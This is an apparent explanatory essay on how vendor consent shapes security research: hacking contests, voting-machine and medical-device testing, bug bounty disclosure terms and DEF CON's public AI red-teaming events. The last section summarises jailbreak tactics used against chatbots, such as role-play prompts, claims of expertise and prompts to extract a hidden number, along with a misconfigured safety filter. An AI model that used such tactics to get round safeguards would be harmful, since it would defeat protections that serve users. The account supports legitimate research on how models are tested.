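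### Sponsors and AI products in 2026

Both of the 2026 contests discussed here included AI products, but their organiser did not name an AI developer as a sponsor of either. The co-sponsor in Berlin was Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose employees were barred from competing. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) explains that AWS's support let ZDI raise the prize for Firecracker, AWS's software for keeping customers' programs apart, to $100,000. AWS therefore got more attention for its own product, which is the main thing a sponsor can buy at Pwn2Own.

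The targets in Berlin also included the coding tool Cursor and several Nvidia products. On the last day, a contestant won $20,000 for breaking into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The organiser did not need OpenAI or Anthropic to agree to the attacks on their tools, because the tools run on an ordinary computer that the organiser can set up itself.

ZDI named no co-sponsor when it announced the Irish contest in July, although WhatsApp was again a target. The contest paid $1,262,000 for 98 previously unknown flaws, according to Gibson (2026), in *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*. The year before, with Meta's support, it had paid $1,024,750 for 73. The totals are not directly comparable because the targets had changed, but ZDI could evidently run a large contest without Meta. Attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone alone earned $560,000, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google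 Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*.

ZDI can risk annoying a vendor partly because it has other sources of money, and partly because anyone can buy a phone or download a browser. Voting machines are harder to get because their makers sell them to governments, and a researcher who wants a current model usually needs permission.

### Voting machines, with and without the makers' consent

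DEF CON's Voting Village opened in July 2017 with more than 25 pieces of election equipment. Its organisers had bought the equipment second-hand, on eBay and at government surplus sales, without asking the makers. A recent exemption from US copyright law allowed researchers to examine voting machines they had lawfully acquired. Anyone with a DEF CON badge could take part.

A Danish researcher, Carsten Schürmann, took control of one machine over its wireless connection within the first couple of hours. Virginia had already banned that model in 2015, so the result mattered less than the headlines suggested. Another device, which poll workers had used to check in voters, still held the records of about 650,000 people in Tennessee. By the time the village published its report in October, Virginia had also dropped its remaining paperless touchscreen machines, and state officials had cited the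 DEF CON results among their reasons.

Manufacturers objected that hackers at the village could open machines and work on them for hours, without the poll workers and other safeguards of a real election. This objection is fair. A flaw that takes an hour with a screwdriver to exploit may be no use to someone in a polling booth, and the village's publicity did not always make this clear. In 2018 Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US maker, also told a group of senators that forums open to anonymous hackers might help foreign spies.

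The complaint that the machines were out of date became less convincing as the village got newer ones. Its organisers reported in 2019 that participants had access to more than 100 machines, all of them models still certified somewhere in the United States, and had compromised every type. Some of the flaws were already known. The 2018 report described one in an ES&S ballot scanner that researchers working for Ohio had reported about a decade earlier.

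In September 2023 several manufacturers, including ES&S, tried a different approach, the Election Security Research Forum. The manufacturers were members of its organiser, the IT-ISAC, an industry group through which technology companies share information about threats. They brought current scanners, ballot-marking devices and voter check-in equipment for a small group of invited researchers to test over a few days. The researchers agreed to coordinated disclosure.

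| | Voting Village, from 2017 | Election Security Research Forum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Second-hand machines, some obsolete and some still in use | Current machines, chosen and supplied by their makers |
| Participants | Anyone attending DEF CON | A small invited group |
| Findings published | Public reports describing flaws in named machines | No comparable public list of flaws is known |
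| Time to publication | About seven to eleven weeks in its first three years | Makers hear first, with time to respond |
| Makers' reactions | Mostly critical, especially of the setting | Supportive, since they had helped design it |

The forum may have produced no public list of flaws because the researchers found little in a few days with unfamiliar equipment, because the makers were still repairing what they found, or because nobody wanted to publish. Changes to voting software also take unusually long, because a government must often certify a new version before anyone can use it. Makers therefore have a better reason for delay than most vendors, but outsiders also find the delay harder to judge.

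Researchers can sometimes test current voting machines without getting the maker's consent or buying them second-hand. In a lawsuit over Georgia's elections, the court gave the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman access to the state's Dominion touchscreen machines, and he spent about twelve weeks testing them. He finished his report on serious flaws in July 2021, but the court kept it sealed until June 2023. Dominion had an updated version by then, but Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 election. Halderman had newer machines and much more time than visitors to the village, and Dominion had no veto, but he had to wait almost two years to publish.

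### The medical-device lab

The best case for cooperation is probably the medical device lab at DEF CON's Biohacking Village. Manufacturers such as BD, which makes drug pumps and other hospital equipment, bring devices for researchers to attack and send engineers to sit with the researchers. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, publicly encouraged makers to take part. Researchers who find a flaw report it to the manufacturer first.

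The vendor's help is valuable because many of the devices are expensive and difficult to set up. Its engineers can also quickly tell a researcher whether strange behaviour is a flaw, which might take the researcher weeks to work out alone. Testing at the event is much safer than testing equipment in a working hospital.

The lab's record is hard to assess from outside. When the US government publishes a warning about a medical device, it normally credits the person who reported the flaw but seldom says where they found it. No well-known tally exists of flaws found at the lab, so its reputation rests largely on the accounts of people who took part. These accounts have been favourable, but the manufacturers and researchers who come back every year are the ones who like the arrangement.

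Medtronic's dispute with two researchers shows what can happen without that kind of cooperation. In January 2017, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts told the company about flaws in the equipment that doctors use to adjust pacemakers. They did not think it took the problem seriously enough, and in August 2018 they demonstrated an attack at Black Hat. Two months later, Medtronic switched off internet updates for the equipment and the FDA issued a warning. If Medtronic's engineers had been working alongside the researchers, the company might have acted more than a year sooner. But Rios and Butts were free to demonstrate the attack because they had not promised to wait until Medtronic was ready.

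The FDA also makes the lab less dependent on manufacturers' goodwill. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-connected medical devices to give the agency a plan for handling reports of flaws, including coordinated disclosure. A company that ignores what it learns at DEF CON may have to explain why to the FDA. No federal agency has the same power over voting machines, because national certification is voluntary unless a state requires it.

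### What vendors get for their consent

Researchers clearly get newer products when the vendor consents. The makers brought current voting machines to the 2023 forum, while the village had to use whatever it could get second-hand. The evidence that consent also leads to faster repairs is good for Chrome in 2012, plausible for medical devices and weak for voting machines, where certification can delay a fix that already exists.

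In exchange for a vendor's support, researchers lose some control over scope and timing. A manufacturer that supplies the equipment can hold back its worst product, and one that expects to do badly may not come at all. This is also a kind of selection, but of vendors instead of researchers. A visitor to the device lab sees only the companies willing to take part, and could easily leave with too good an impression of the industry.

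Pwn2Own concedes less to vendors because ZDI doesn't need permission for most of its targets. Google withdrew in 2012, and contestants still broke Chrome at both contests. If ES&S had withdrawn from the research forum, nobody there could have tested its machines.

Events held without vendors' consent may also make vendors more willing to cooperate. ES&S criticised the Voting Village in 2018, published a policy for receiving reports from researchers in 2020, and brought its machines to the forum in 2023. The company had other reasons to change, including pressure from Congress, so this sequence suggests but does not prove that the Village influenced it. But ES&S must have known that hackers would keep testing its equipment at DEF CON whether it cooperated or not. A vendor whose product runs only on its own computers is under less pressure, because hackers cannot buy a used copy to test.

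## What do bug bounty contracts let researchers publish?

A bug bounty is a common way to get permission to test a product that runs only on the vendor's own computers, but the permission comes with a contract. On four of the main platforms (HackerOne, Bugcrowd, YesWeHack and Intigriti), that contract usually lets the vendor stop a researcher from publishing a flaw, even after the vendor has fixed it. Some researchers have published anyway and forced vendors to act, but they lost a reward or their access to the programme.

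### Who can publish, and when

HackerOne gives researchers the most freedom of the four. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, revised on 27 July 2026, a researcher can ask to publish a report once the vendor has closed it. By default, a report that the vendor has marked "resolved" becomes public within 30 days of the request unless someone objects. A vendor can instead require its approval for each publication, or turn publication off. According to HackerOne's *Disclosure*, only private programmes can turn it off completely.

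However, a vendor's own programme policy overrides these settings. FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, takes reports through HackerOne. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* requires researchers to get FINRA's consent before discussing the programme or any flaw they found through it, even if FINRA has already fixed the flaw.

HackerOne's rules are also inconsistent. The *Code of Conduct* requires researchers to get explicit approval before they reveal any details. The *Post-Submission Guide* also says approval is "always required", but it describes reports that become public automatically when the vendor does not respond. Researchers who want to keep their accounts would be wise to wait for explicit approval.

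Bugcrowd recommends that new public programmes use its own version of coordinated disclosure, which lets researchers publish only if the vendor agrees. It sets no deadline for the vendor to agree. If a programme's policy is missing or unclear, Bugcrowd expects researchers not to publish.

Intigriti requires two approvals before a researcher can publish. Under its *Researcher Terms & Conditions*, the vendor has to agree to publication and can remove parts of the report first. Its *Community Code of Conduct* also requires approval from Intigriti's own staff. Until both have agreed, the researcher can't reveal even the report's title, the size of the reward or the vendor's name.

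YesWeHack seems to have the strictest rules. *The Disclosure Gap*, by an anonymous bounty hunter called binreaper, compared five platforms' terms as of March 2026 and found that YesWeHack had no procedure for asking to publish. Its researchers also had to delete their own reports when a programme ended. The comparison is out of date on HackerOne, which changed its rules in July, but it still matches Bugcrowd's and Intigriti's current terms.

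### Rejected reports, ownership and penalties

Vendors reject many reports because someone else has already reported the flaw, it is outside the programme's scope, or they think it is harmless. All four platforms forbid researchers from publishing even these rejected reports without permission. HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* states that disagreeing with a report's rating is no excuse for doing so.

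There is a good reason to bar researchers from publishing flaws that a vendor has dismissed, since the vendor may have dismissed a real flaw by mistake, and publishing it would help attackers. But the rule also lets a vendor deny that a flaw exists while preventing the researcher who found it from publicly proving otherwise.

Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, a researcher who wants to keep the right to publish a flaw outside a programme's scope should report it directly to the vendor. The researcher must therefore choose before knowing how the vendor will respond. On Intigriti, researchers must choose even earlier, because the terms apply as soon as they start testing. Intigriti also generally expects a report within 48 hours of discovery, and Kiteworks, which runs a programme on YesWeHack, pays only for flaws reported within 24 hours. These deadlines help vendors fix flaws quickly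 but leave researchers little time to get advice.

The platforms differ more on who owns a report. HackerOne (2026) claims no ownership, although it and the vendor get permanent licences to use the report. Intigriti's researchers also keep their rights. Researchers on Bugcrowd transfer the rights in their findings to the platform. In its contract with vendors, the *Terms and Conditions* (2025), YesWeHack promises to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its rules for researchers transfer ownership to the vendor.

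Owning a report probably matters less than it seems, because researchers on Intigriti own their reports but can't show them to anyone. But ownership could matter in court. As binreaper points out, a Bugcrowd researcher who challenged the confidentiality rule would be arguing about somebody else's property.

HackerOne's standard penalty for publishing without permission is a final warning the first time and a permanent ban the second. Under Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards*, researchers get four penalty points for publishing, three for threatening to publish, and two for revealing that a private programme exists. Four points normally lead to a suspension and five to a ban. Contacting a vendor outside the platform adds one point, so a researcher who does that and publishes once can be banned. According to binreaper, researchers on YesWeHack start with seven points and lose five for revealing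 confidential information, which leads to a one-month suspension.

Intigriti can restrict a researcher's invitations, payments or access, and a researcher who breaks confidentiality is liable for any damage this causes. Vendors can enforce these terms directly. But researchers can appeal every 30 days, and Intigriti can refer an appeal to experts at the University of Leuven, so the final decision does not have to be made by a company that vendors pay.

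For some researchers, the worst risk of publishing without approval may be legal. On Intigriti, researchers have a vendor's permission to test its systems only if they follow the terms, including those on confidentiality. YesWeHack's vendors promise not to sue researchers, but only if they follow the rules. A researcher who publishes without approval could therefore lose both their account and the protection that made the testing legal.

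### When would the public find out?

If a researcher reports a serious flaw and the vendor never answers, when the public may learn the details depends mostly on where the researcher sent the report.

| Who handles the report | Earliest date for publishing details |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws | Day 45 |
| Project Zero, a team of researchers at Google | Day 90 |
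| The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) | Day 120 |
| HackerOne's standard setting, under its 2019 rules | Day 180 |
| HackerOne's standard setting, since July 2026 | 180 days after a formal request, which the researcher can't make until someone closes the report |
| A private programme | Possibly never |

The source for the CERT/CC, Project Zero and ZDI deadlines is binreaper. All three organisations set their own deadlines and don't need the vendor's agreement to publish. They sometimes release information before the deadline. Since 2025 Project Zero has announced which product is affected within about a week of reporting a flaw, and ZDI's policy has allowed it to publish after about three weeks if it cannot reach the vendor.

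Researchers can also wait longer to publish when a vendor cooperates. The security company Trail of Bits has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similar to Project Zero's. A vendor that releases a fix within 90 days gets another 30 before the company publishes the details, so that customers have time to install the fix. A vendor that needs slightly longer than 90 days can ask for 14 more.

HackerOne's rules used to come closer to setting a deadline. The 2019 version of its *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* let a researcher publish if 180 days had passed and the vendor was "unable or unwilling" to give a timetable. Since July 2026, the 180 days have run from an unanswered request to publish, and the researcher must send a reminder at least every 30 days. A vendor that never reads its messages may never close the report, and then the 180 days never begin. HackerOne's mediators could step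 in, but the rules set no date by which they must.

Under the new rules, a vendor can also keep a report private more reliably by refusing a request to publish than by ignoring it. Suppose the vendor closes the report as harmless on day 60, and the researcher asks to publish that day. If the vendor ignores the request and every reminder, the researcher can publish on day 240, provided the programme's policy doesn't forbid it. If the vendor replies "no" on day 61, the report stays private indefinitely. If the vendor instead marks the flaw "resolved" on day 60 and then ignores the request, the report becomes public by day 90 under the standard setting, which is when Project Zero would publish details of an unfixed flaw.

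If researchers did not want to accept a private programme's secrecy, HackerOne used to suggest reporting to the vendor outside the programme or asking HackerOne for help with disclosure. It now tells people who intend to publish not to take part.

By contrast, new programmes on Federacy, another bounty platform, by default let researchers publish after 90 days even without the vendor's permission, according to Federacy's *What is a Disclosure Policy?* Vendors can choose a stricter policy.

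### Researchers who published anyway

The clearest case of a researcher refusing payment for his silence involved the video-call company Zoom. In March 2019, Jonathan Leitschuh told Zoom that its Mac software let any website put a visitor into a video call with their camera on. The software also installed a small web server, which stayed on the computer after the user removed Zoom and could reinstall it.

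Zoom offered Leitschuh a reward through a private bounty, but he declined because the terms would have stopped him from describing the flaw even after a fix. He gave the company 90 days and published on 8 July. Zoom initially defended the web server as a convenience for users, but released an update removing it the next day. On 10 July Apple sent out its own update to delete the server from Macs. Zoom had known about the problem for more than three months, but Leitschuh's private messages had not persuaded it to remove the server.

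In June 2019 Vasily Kravets used the bounty platform HackerOne to report a flaw in Steam, Valve's software for selling video games. The flaw could let a malicious program already on a Windows computer take full control of it. HackerOne's staff rejected the report as outside the programme's scope and later told him not to publish. He published on 7 August. Valve released a fix within about a week, but Kravets said the company had banned him from its programme. On 20 August he published a second Steam flaw, explaining that he no longer had a way to report it.

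Two days later Valve called the original rejection a mistake and changed its rules to cover this kind of flaw. The new policy was an improvement, and Valve would probably not have adopted it so quickly if Kravets had kept quiet. But he had also published flaws before Valve had fixed them, which gave attackers a chance to use them. HackerOne or Valve could easily have avoided this harm by taking his first report seriously.

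In a third case, John Jackson reported a flaw to Ford through HackerOne. Ford fixed it, but Jackson said the company ignored his repeated requests to make it public. He published his account in October 2021, more than six months after the fix. According to TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes* (2022), Jackson said HackerOne had broken its own 180-day policy and banned him from Ford's programme. If he was right, researchers could not rely even on the old deadline.

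Leitschuh had the strongest position because he had never accepted the bounty's terms, so Zoom could withhold only the reward. Kravets and Jackson had used a platform, and each said he lost access to the programme he had criticised. None of the three had adversarial independence, because each could publish his findings only by giving up what the programme offered him.

These cases are well known partly because the researchers published. Nobody can count the researchers who accepted a reward and stayed silent about a flaw the vendor never repaired, because their contracts forbid them to mention it. The cases are therefore evidence that publishing can force a vendor to act, but not of how often researchers take the risk of publishing.

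### Voatz and Uber

HackerOne has sometimes sided with researchers against a paying customer. In February 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published flaws in Voatz, a voting app that some US states had tried out. Voatz dismissed their work, partly because they had taken apart the app and built an imitation of the company's server instead of testing the real one through its HackerOne programme. In March, Trail of Bits, which Voatz had helped to hire, confirmed the flaws.

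HackerOne ended Voatz's programme at the end of that month, citing the company's behaviour towards researchers. Press reports described it as the first time HackerOne had expelled a customer. Voatz had also told state officials about an apparent attempt to break into its system in 2018. The FBI investigated the attempt, which reporters later linked to students at the University of Michigan.

HackerOne deserves some credit for giving up Voatz as a customer, but it acted only after outsiders who had avoided the bounty showed publicly that Voatz was insecure. Expelling a vendor also does little for its users, because the vendor can keep selling its product and researchers have one fewer place to report flaws. A deadline that applied to every customer would probably do more good than the occasional expulsion.

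Uber used a bounty to hide a crime. In November 2016, two hackers told the company that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its HackerOne programme, which normally paid no more than $10,000, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, was already investigating Uber's security.

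Uber's new management revealed the breach in November 2017 and dismissed Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation in May 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. The court rejected his argument that an agreement signed afterwards could make the hackers' access lawful.

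The hackers had demanded money for stolen data, so the case is weak evidence of how vendors treat honest researchers. It does show why confidentiality needs limits, because a payment and an NDA looked enough like an ordinary bounty to help keep a huge breach secret for a year. HackerOne's current code lets researchers report a flaw to government agencies where the law protects such reports, but that does not help customers until an agency acts.

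### Are vendors buying silence?

In 2020 the journalist J. M. Porup investigated bounty platforms for the magazine CSO and concluded that many vendors were paying for silence more than for security. *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* (Schneier, 2020) published extracts from the investigation. Porup described money as the reward for researchers who kept quiet and the loss of safe harbor as the threat against those who did not. Intigriti's terms support the point about safe harbor, since its researchers have permission to test only while they follow the rules.

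Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's chief policy officer from 2014 to 2016, was among the sources who called the system a "perversion" of disclosure. In TechTarget's *Hackers vs. lawyers* (2021), she accused some companies of persuading a researcher who had already found a flaw to join a private programme with no other participants. The researcher would think that others might report the flaw first, and would sign an NDA to claim the reward. Moussouris runs a company that advises vendors on handling reports, so she competes with the platforms for some business, but she also knows how they work from her time at HackerOne.

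Wladimir Palant, a security researcher who had used both HackerOne and Bugcrowd, argued in 2018 that secrecy made it easier for vendors to treat researchers badly. Researchers who think a vendor has cheated them can warn others if the programme is public, but they can't even reveal that a private programme exists. Palant thought some companies chose private programmes because they kept making the same mistakes and did not want customers to find out.

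He also pointed out that bounties reward individual bugs. If a researcher reports that a product's whole design is weak but doesn't demonstrate an attack, the report will probably be closed without payment. A vendor with a confidential bounty can therefore learn of many bugs to fix while the most important criticism is neither paid for nor published.

Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens interviewed bounty hunters for *Bounty Everything* (2022) and treated these complaints as part of a wider problem of insecure work. Platforms pay hunters for each accepted bug, so hunters earn nothing for searches that find no bugs or for reports that a vendor rejects. Someone who depends on this income has more to lose by publishing than Leitschuh did, especially if a ban also takes away the reputation score that brings invitations.

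The bounty platform Bugcrowd reasonably replies that companies are used to confidential security testing and would not open some of their systems to outsiders without it. It also says it tries to talk customers out of non-disclosure in public programmes. Its founder, Casey Ellis, told TechTarget that companies should "crawl, then walk, then run" before opening a public bounty. A company with two security engineers and no experience of handling reports could be overwhelmed if it received hundreds in its first week.

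Researchers also join private programmes willingly. HackerOne tells new hackers that they face less competition there, and Palant agreed that this was the main attraction. If confidentiality persuades a bank to let 50 researchers test a system that would otherwise go untested, the bank's customers are safer even if they never hear the results.

But this argument mostly supports secrecy while a vendor learns to handle reports and repair flaws. It does not justify requiring a researcher to get permission years after a fix, or keeping a rejected report secret at all. The platforms could test their argument by publishing how many private programmes later become public, and how many flaws companies fix in the meantime. If most programmes stay private for years, "crawl, then walk" would describe them poorly.

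The figures platforms publish do not settle what researchers may publish. According to Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, 66% of organisations allow coordinated disclosure for nearly all flaws. If "coordinated disclosure" has Bugcrowd's usual meaning here, those organisations still decide whether each report becomes public. Wachs found that few of HackerOne's publicly listed reports had their contents disclosed, which suggests that little may be published even where policy allows it.

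HackerOne's figures on disputes have a similar weakness. Chris Evans, HackerOne's chief hacking officer, who had criticised Pwn2Own's rules while at Google, told TechTarget in 2022 that mediators had ruled for the researcher in 74% of valid requests. Tommy DeVoss, one of the platform's highest earners, said that mediation had historically been "worthless", although he thought it was improving. Both could be right, because the 74% covers only requests that HackerOne judged valid. Evans's examples of a successful outcome involved correct ratings, prompt payment and vendors keeping to their policies, and a researcher could get all of these and still not be allowed to publish.

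Vendors can reduce the problem by separating the reward from the right to report. RIPE NCC, which manages internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs a bounty on Intigriti. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also allows researchers who do not want a reward to report flaws by e-mail, without joining the platform or giving their real names. But this option would have been little use to Kravets, who used the official channel in good faith and learned how Valve would respond only after he had submitted his report.

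## Who controlled the results of the public AI red-teaming events at DEF CON?

In 2021, the AI Village hosted what it calls the first public bias bounty at DEF CON, where Twitter offered prizes for evidence of bias in the software it used to crop pictures. The village's later events tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2023, the vendors had a lot of control over the results because the organisers had agreed not to reveal which company's model had failed. In 2024, the vendor judged the entries itself but had less control over what people could find out, because anyone could download its model and repeat the tests.

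### How the vendors agreed to come in 2023

Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, began planning a public test of AI models in 2022, and a few vendors were interested. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell writes that no vendor wanted to take part after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and people started posting its failures online without telling the company first. His friends at the companies understood that the village would report flaws privately, but the companies' lawyers and communications staff did not. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel the test.

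Austin Carson, the founder of the nonprofit SeedAI, revived the plan. He arranged a trial at the South by Southwest festival in March with an open model and 30 community college students. The White House's science office liked the event, and its support helped bring the vendors back. Eight companies supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The village and SeedAI ran the challenge with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Rumman Chowdhury, whose team at Twitter had organized the 2021 bounty.

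The vendors were in a strong position to set terms because nobody could buy a copy of the model behind ChatGPT. The negotiations ended with two extra conditions. The organisers would hide which company had made each model and wait until six months after DEF CON to disclose what participants found. Cattell told CyberScoop in *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like", so at least some of the terms probably came from the vendors.

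Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, built the platform for the challenge. The organisers needed accounts that the vendors would not ban for repeated offensive requests, and Scale already stored similar credentials because most of the vendors were its customers. The choice was practical, and nobody is known to have accused Scale of favouring its customers. But every conversation in the challenge passed through a company that most of the vendors paid.

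### Fifty minutes and 21 tasks

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The tasks included making a model do a sum wrong, reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a false story about a politician, and call one group of people less valuable than another.

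Chowdhury said her organisation had designed the tasks "in equal partnership" with the companies, the White House and civil society groups. The vendors therefore helped to decide what would count as a failure of their own products. They agreed to several tasks about serious harms, such as racism, defamation and human rights abuses. But a participant who found a serious problem outside the 21 tasks could not score points for it.

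Judging was the most independent part of the event. A panel that Business Wire described as independent awarded the points. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slide deck, reports that participants submitted 6,384 conversations and the judges accepted 2,702. Judging was harder than at Pwn2Own. CyberScoop reported that the judges disagreed about a conversation in which a participant got a model to rank doctors above other professions. Chowdhury thought this meant calling other people less valuable, while some of her fellow judges thought the model had only described the profession's value to society.

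Vendors also supplied equipment for the event. Google provided the laptops, and NVIDIA gave each of the top three participants a graphics processor worth about $4,500. Participants had no obvious reason to attack either company's model less aggressively, because they won prizes by scoring points and did not know whose model they were attacking.

### What the public learned

The organisers published their main report in April 2024, about two months later than planned. They found that the most successful tactics, such as asking a model to play a role or claiming to be an expert, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A user could therefore lead a model into a false answer by accident. The models generally did not make aggressive users more extreme, although they often matched the user's tone. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* highlighted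 the finding that chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their rules.

None of this showed the public which products were safest. Participants noticed large differences between the models, and CyberScoop reported that at least one had few or no safeguards, but the published conversations did not identify the vendors. According to the report's text, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection.

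This makes any overall failure rate hard to interpret. If the eight models failed 19% of the time on average, they might all have failed about equally often, or seven might have failed 10% of the time and the eighth about 80%. A school choosing a chatbot would want to know which, while the eighth model's company would have a strong reason to prefer that only the average be reported.

The vendors had a fair argument for anonymity, because comparing one company's research model with another's finished product would be misleading. However, the vendors had chosen which systems to supply. The organisers could have published the names with a description of each system, but then some vendors might not have taken part.

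Two of the report's five authors worked for Cohere and Google, and the organisers let all their partners, including the vendors, review it before publication. The authors said they did the analysis independently. There is no evidence that a vendor removed anything, and a vendor would have had little reason to try, because the report could not embarrass any company by name.

### The vendor as judge in 2024

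For the second event, in August 2024, the village chose a single target and disclosed that it was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle. The Institute publishes OLMo's weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) counts 200 reports from 495 participants and $7,400 in bounties, slightly less than DEF CON's own figure. Participants had to show that OLMo did not live up to a claim in its model card, the document describing what a model is for and how well it works. The organisers had deliberately filled the card with claims that OLMo could not meet, so participants had many to disprove.

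One bad answer was usually not enough to show that a claim in the card was false. The card stated, for example, that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Even at a 95% refusal rate, someone who asked 20 such questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The chance of getting five or more would be only about 0.3%, so five answers would be good evidence that the claim was false. This calculation assumes that the questions are a fair sample. A tester who reported only the questions that worked could produce any failure rate, although the platform recorded every prompt, which made selective reporting easier to catch.

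The panel that decided whether the evidence was good enough came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation that worked with the Allen Institute on OLMo. AI Village had promised in its announcement that independent experts would help settle disputes. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who took the participants' side in discussions with the panel, but no case in which an outsider overruled the panel.

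The panel also changed the rules during the event. On the first day, it added $50 payments for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for proof of a systematic flaw. So many people then submitted jailbreaks that, at the end of the day, it stopped paying $50 for them. Both the original standard and the later restriction frustrated one security engineer, but after several conversations with the panel he produced stronger evidence and earned $2,350 in total. The restriction was sensible, since people could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. Still, participants had to accept a vendor's decision to stop paying for a kind of finding it had paid for the day before.

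Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at the Georgetown University think tank CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. He asked OLMo for help with laws that did not exist, and it confidently described them. The panel told him his eight examples were promising but he needed 20, so he wrote 12 more. After he submitted them, the vendor added a warning to the model card that OLMo's advice did not replace a qualified professional's.

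This outcome was useful because it warned users. But it also exposes a weakness in defining a flaw as a broken promise, since a vendor can remove the flaw by promising less. OLMo could still invent laws after the change. A company that expected hostile testers could promise very little in its model card from the start, and then many of its product's failures would not count as flaws.

### Why an open model shifts power

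If the panel rejected a participant's report on OLMo, the participant could still download the model, run the same questions a thousand times and publish the results. This did not require an account that the Allen Institute could close, or the Institute's permission, which most bug bounties would have required. Other people could check the findings in the same way, even if the Institute refused to pay for the report.

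A participant whose submission the judges rejected in 2023 had no such option. She did not know which model had produced the answer, and repeating her questions through an ordinary account might have broken the vendor's terms of service. The 2023 judges were more independent, but participants could challenge the 2024 judges' decisions more easily. In this case, being able to check the result was probably worth more, because even independent judges can be wrong.

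Using an open model did not make every part of the DEF CON event open. A second model, WildGuard, screened the conversations for harmful content. While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the event's version was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. Participants had not been shown this setting, so a test at home might have given different results. McGregor and colleagues disclosed the mistake even though seven of the paper's 13 authors worked for the Allen Institute.

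The two events compare as follows on the six decisions.

| Decision | 2023, eight vendors | 2024, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Each vendor chose which model or system to supply | One named model, with its maker's cooperation |
| Participants | DEF CON attendees, including students whom the organisers brought | DEF CON attendees |
| Rules | Organisers, vendors, government and civil society agreed on 21 tasks | Participants could challenge any promise in the model card, but the vendor's panel changed the standard of proof |
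| Judging | An independent panel | The vendor and its safety partner |
| Publication | No vendor names, and a six-month delay | The organisers promised to publish everything straight after the event, and anyone could repeat tests on the model |
| Consequences | Vendors could refuse to return, or close accounts used for similar tests at home | The vendor could withhold a bounty but not access to the model |

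Publication and consequences improved most, while judging became less independent. It is unclear whether the organisers kept their promise to publish every report and appeal, but they did publish the model card changes and their standard replies to participants.

The improvement may be hard to repeat with a company that sells access to its best model. The Allen Institute had already published its models, so it gave up little by letting people attack one in public. McGregor and colleagues also suggested that commercial vendors use a reputation system like Bugcrowd's and block people whose arguments do not match their data. This would save judges a lot of time, but it would also let a vendor decide who could submit future reports, and the vendor could block a critic it mistook for someone wasting the judges' time.

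### Criticism from the organisers themselves

The harshest published criticism of these events came from people who ran them. In "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", the AI chapter of DEF CON's official review of 2024, Cattell argued that public red teaming of an AI model was "not possible". His reasoning, as DEF CON Franklin published it, was that testers can't tell whether a model has failed until its maker properly explains what it is supposed to do, and few model cards do this. He wanted vendors to accept reports continuously, as they do for ordinary security flaws.

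Cattell did not accuse vendors of suppressing results. His proposal would make vendors' descriptions of their products more important, which is risky if vendors can write those descriptions to suit themselves. He thought the 2024 participants had done well and that some of their tests on security topics were better than the existing ones.

Shea-Blymyer was more worried about misleading statistics, which he warned vendors could use to lie about a model's safety. A model might refuse 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people, and it is not obvious whether the vendor should have to disclose the lower rate.

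In 2025 the AI Village announced a third event with the words "AI red teaming is broken". One complaint was that the earlier findings came in formats that vendors could not easily use at scale. Vendors are unlikely to fix flaws they can't understand, but for independence it matters more that the public could not connect the 2023 findings to a product.

### The case for the events

The organisers had aims besides holding vendors to account. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury said they wanted more people to know how to evaluate language models. They had some success. Participants in 2023 included 220 students from 18 states and more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Tulsa's Greenwood district, who came with a local group. The top earner in 2024 had never heard of model evaluations before the event.

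A wider range of testers also finds different problems. In 2023 a German-speaking doctoral student noticed that models stated false information more confidently in German than in English. Another participant, from Oklahoma, found that a model praised one of the state's early politicians without mentioning his role in passing segregation laws. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that his company had a large evaluation team but could not do this kind of testing at scale alone.

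The 2023 challenge also produced more than 17,000 conversations that outside researchers could study, which the organisers called the largest "semi-public" collection of its kind. Researchers could use it to learn how people mislead chatbots, but not to rank the vendors. There might have been no data without the conditions that the vendors accepted.

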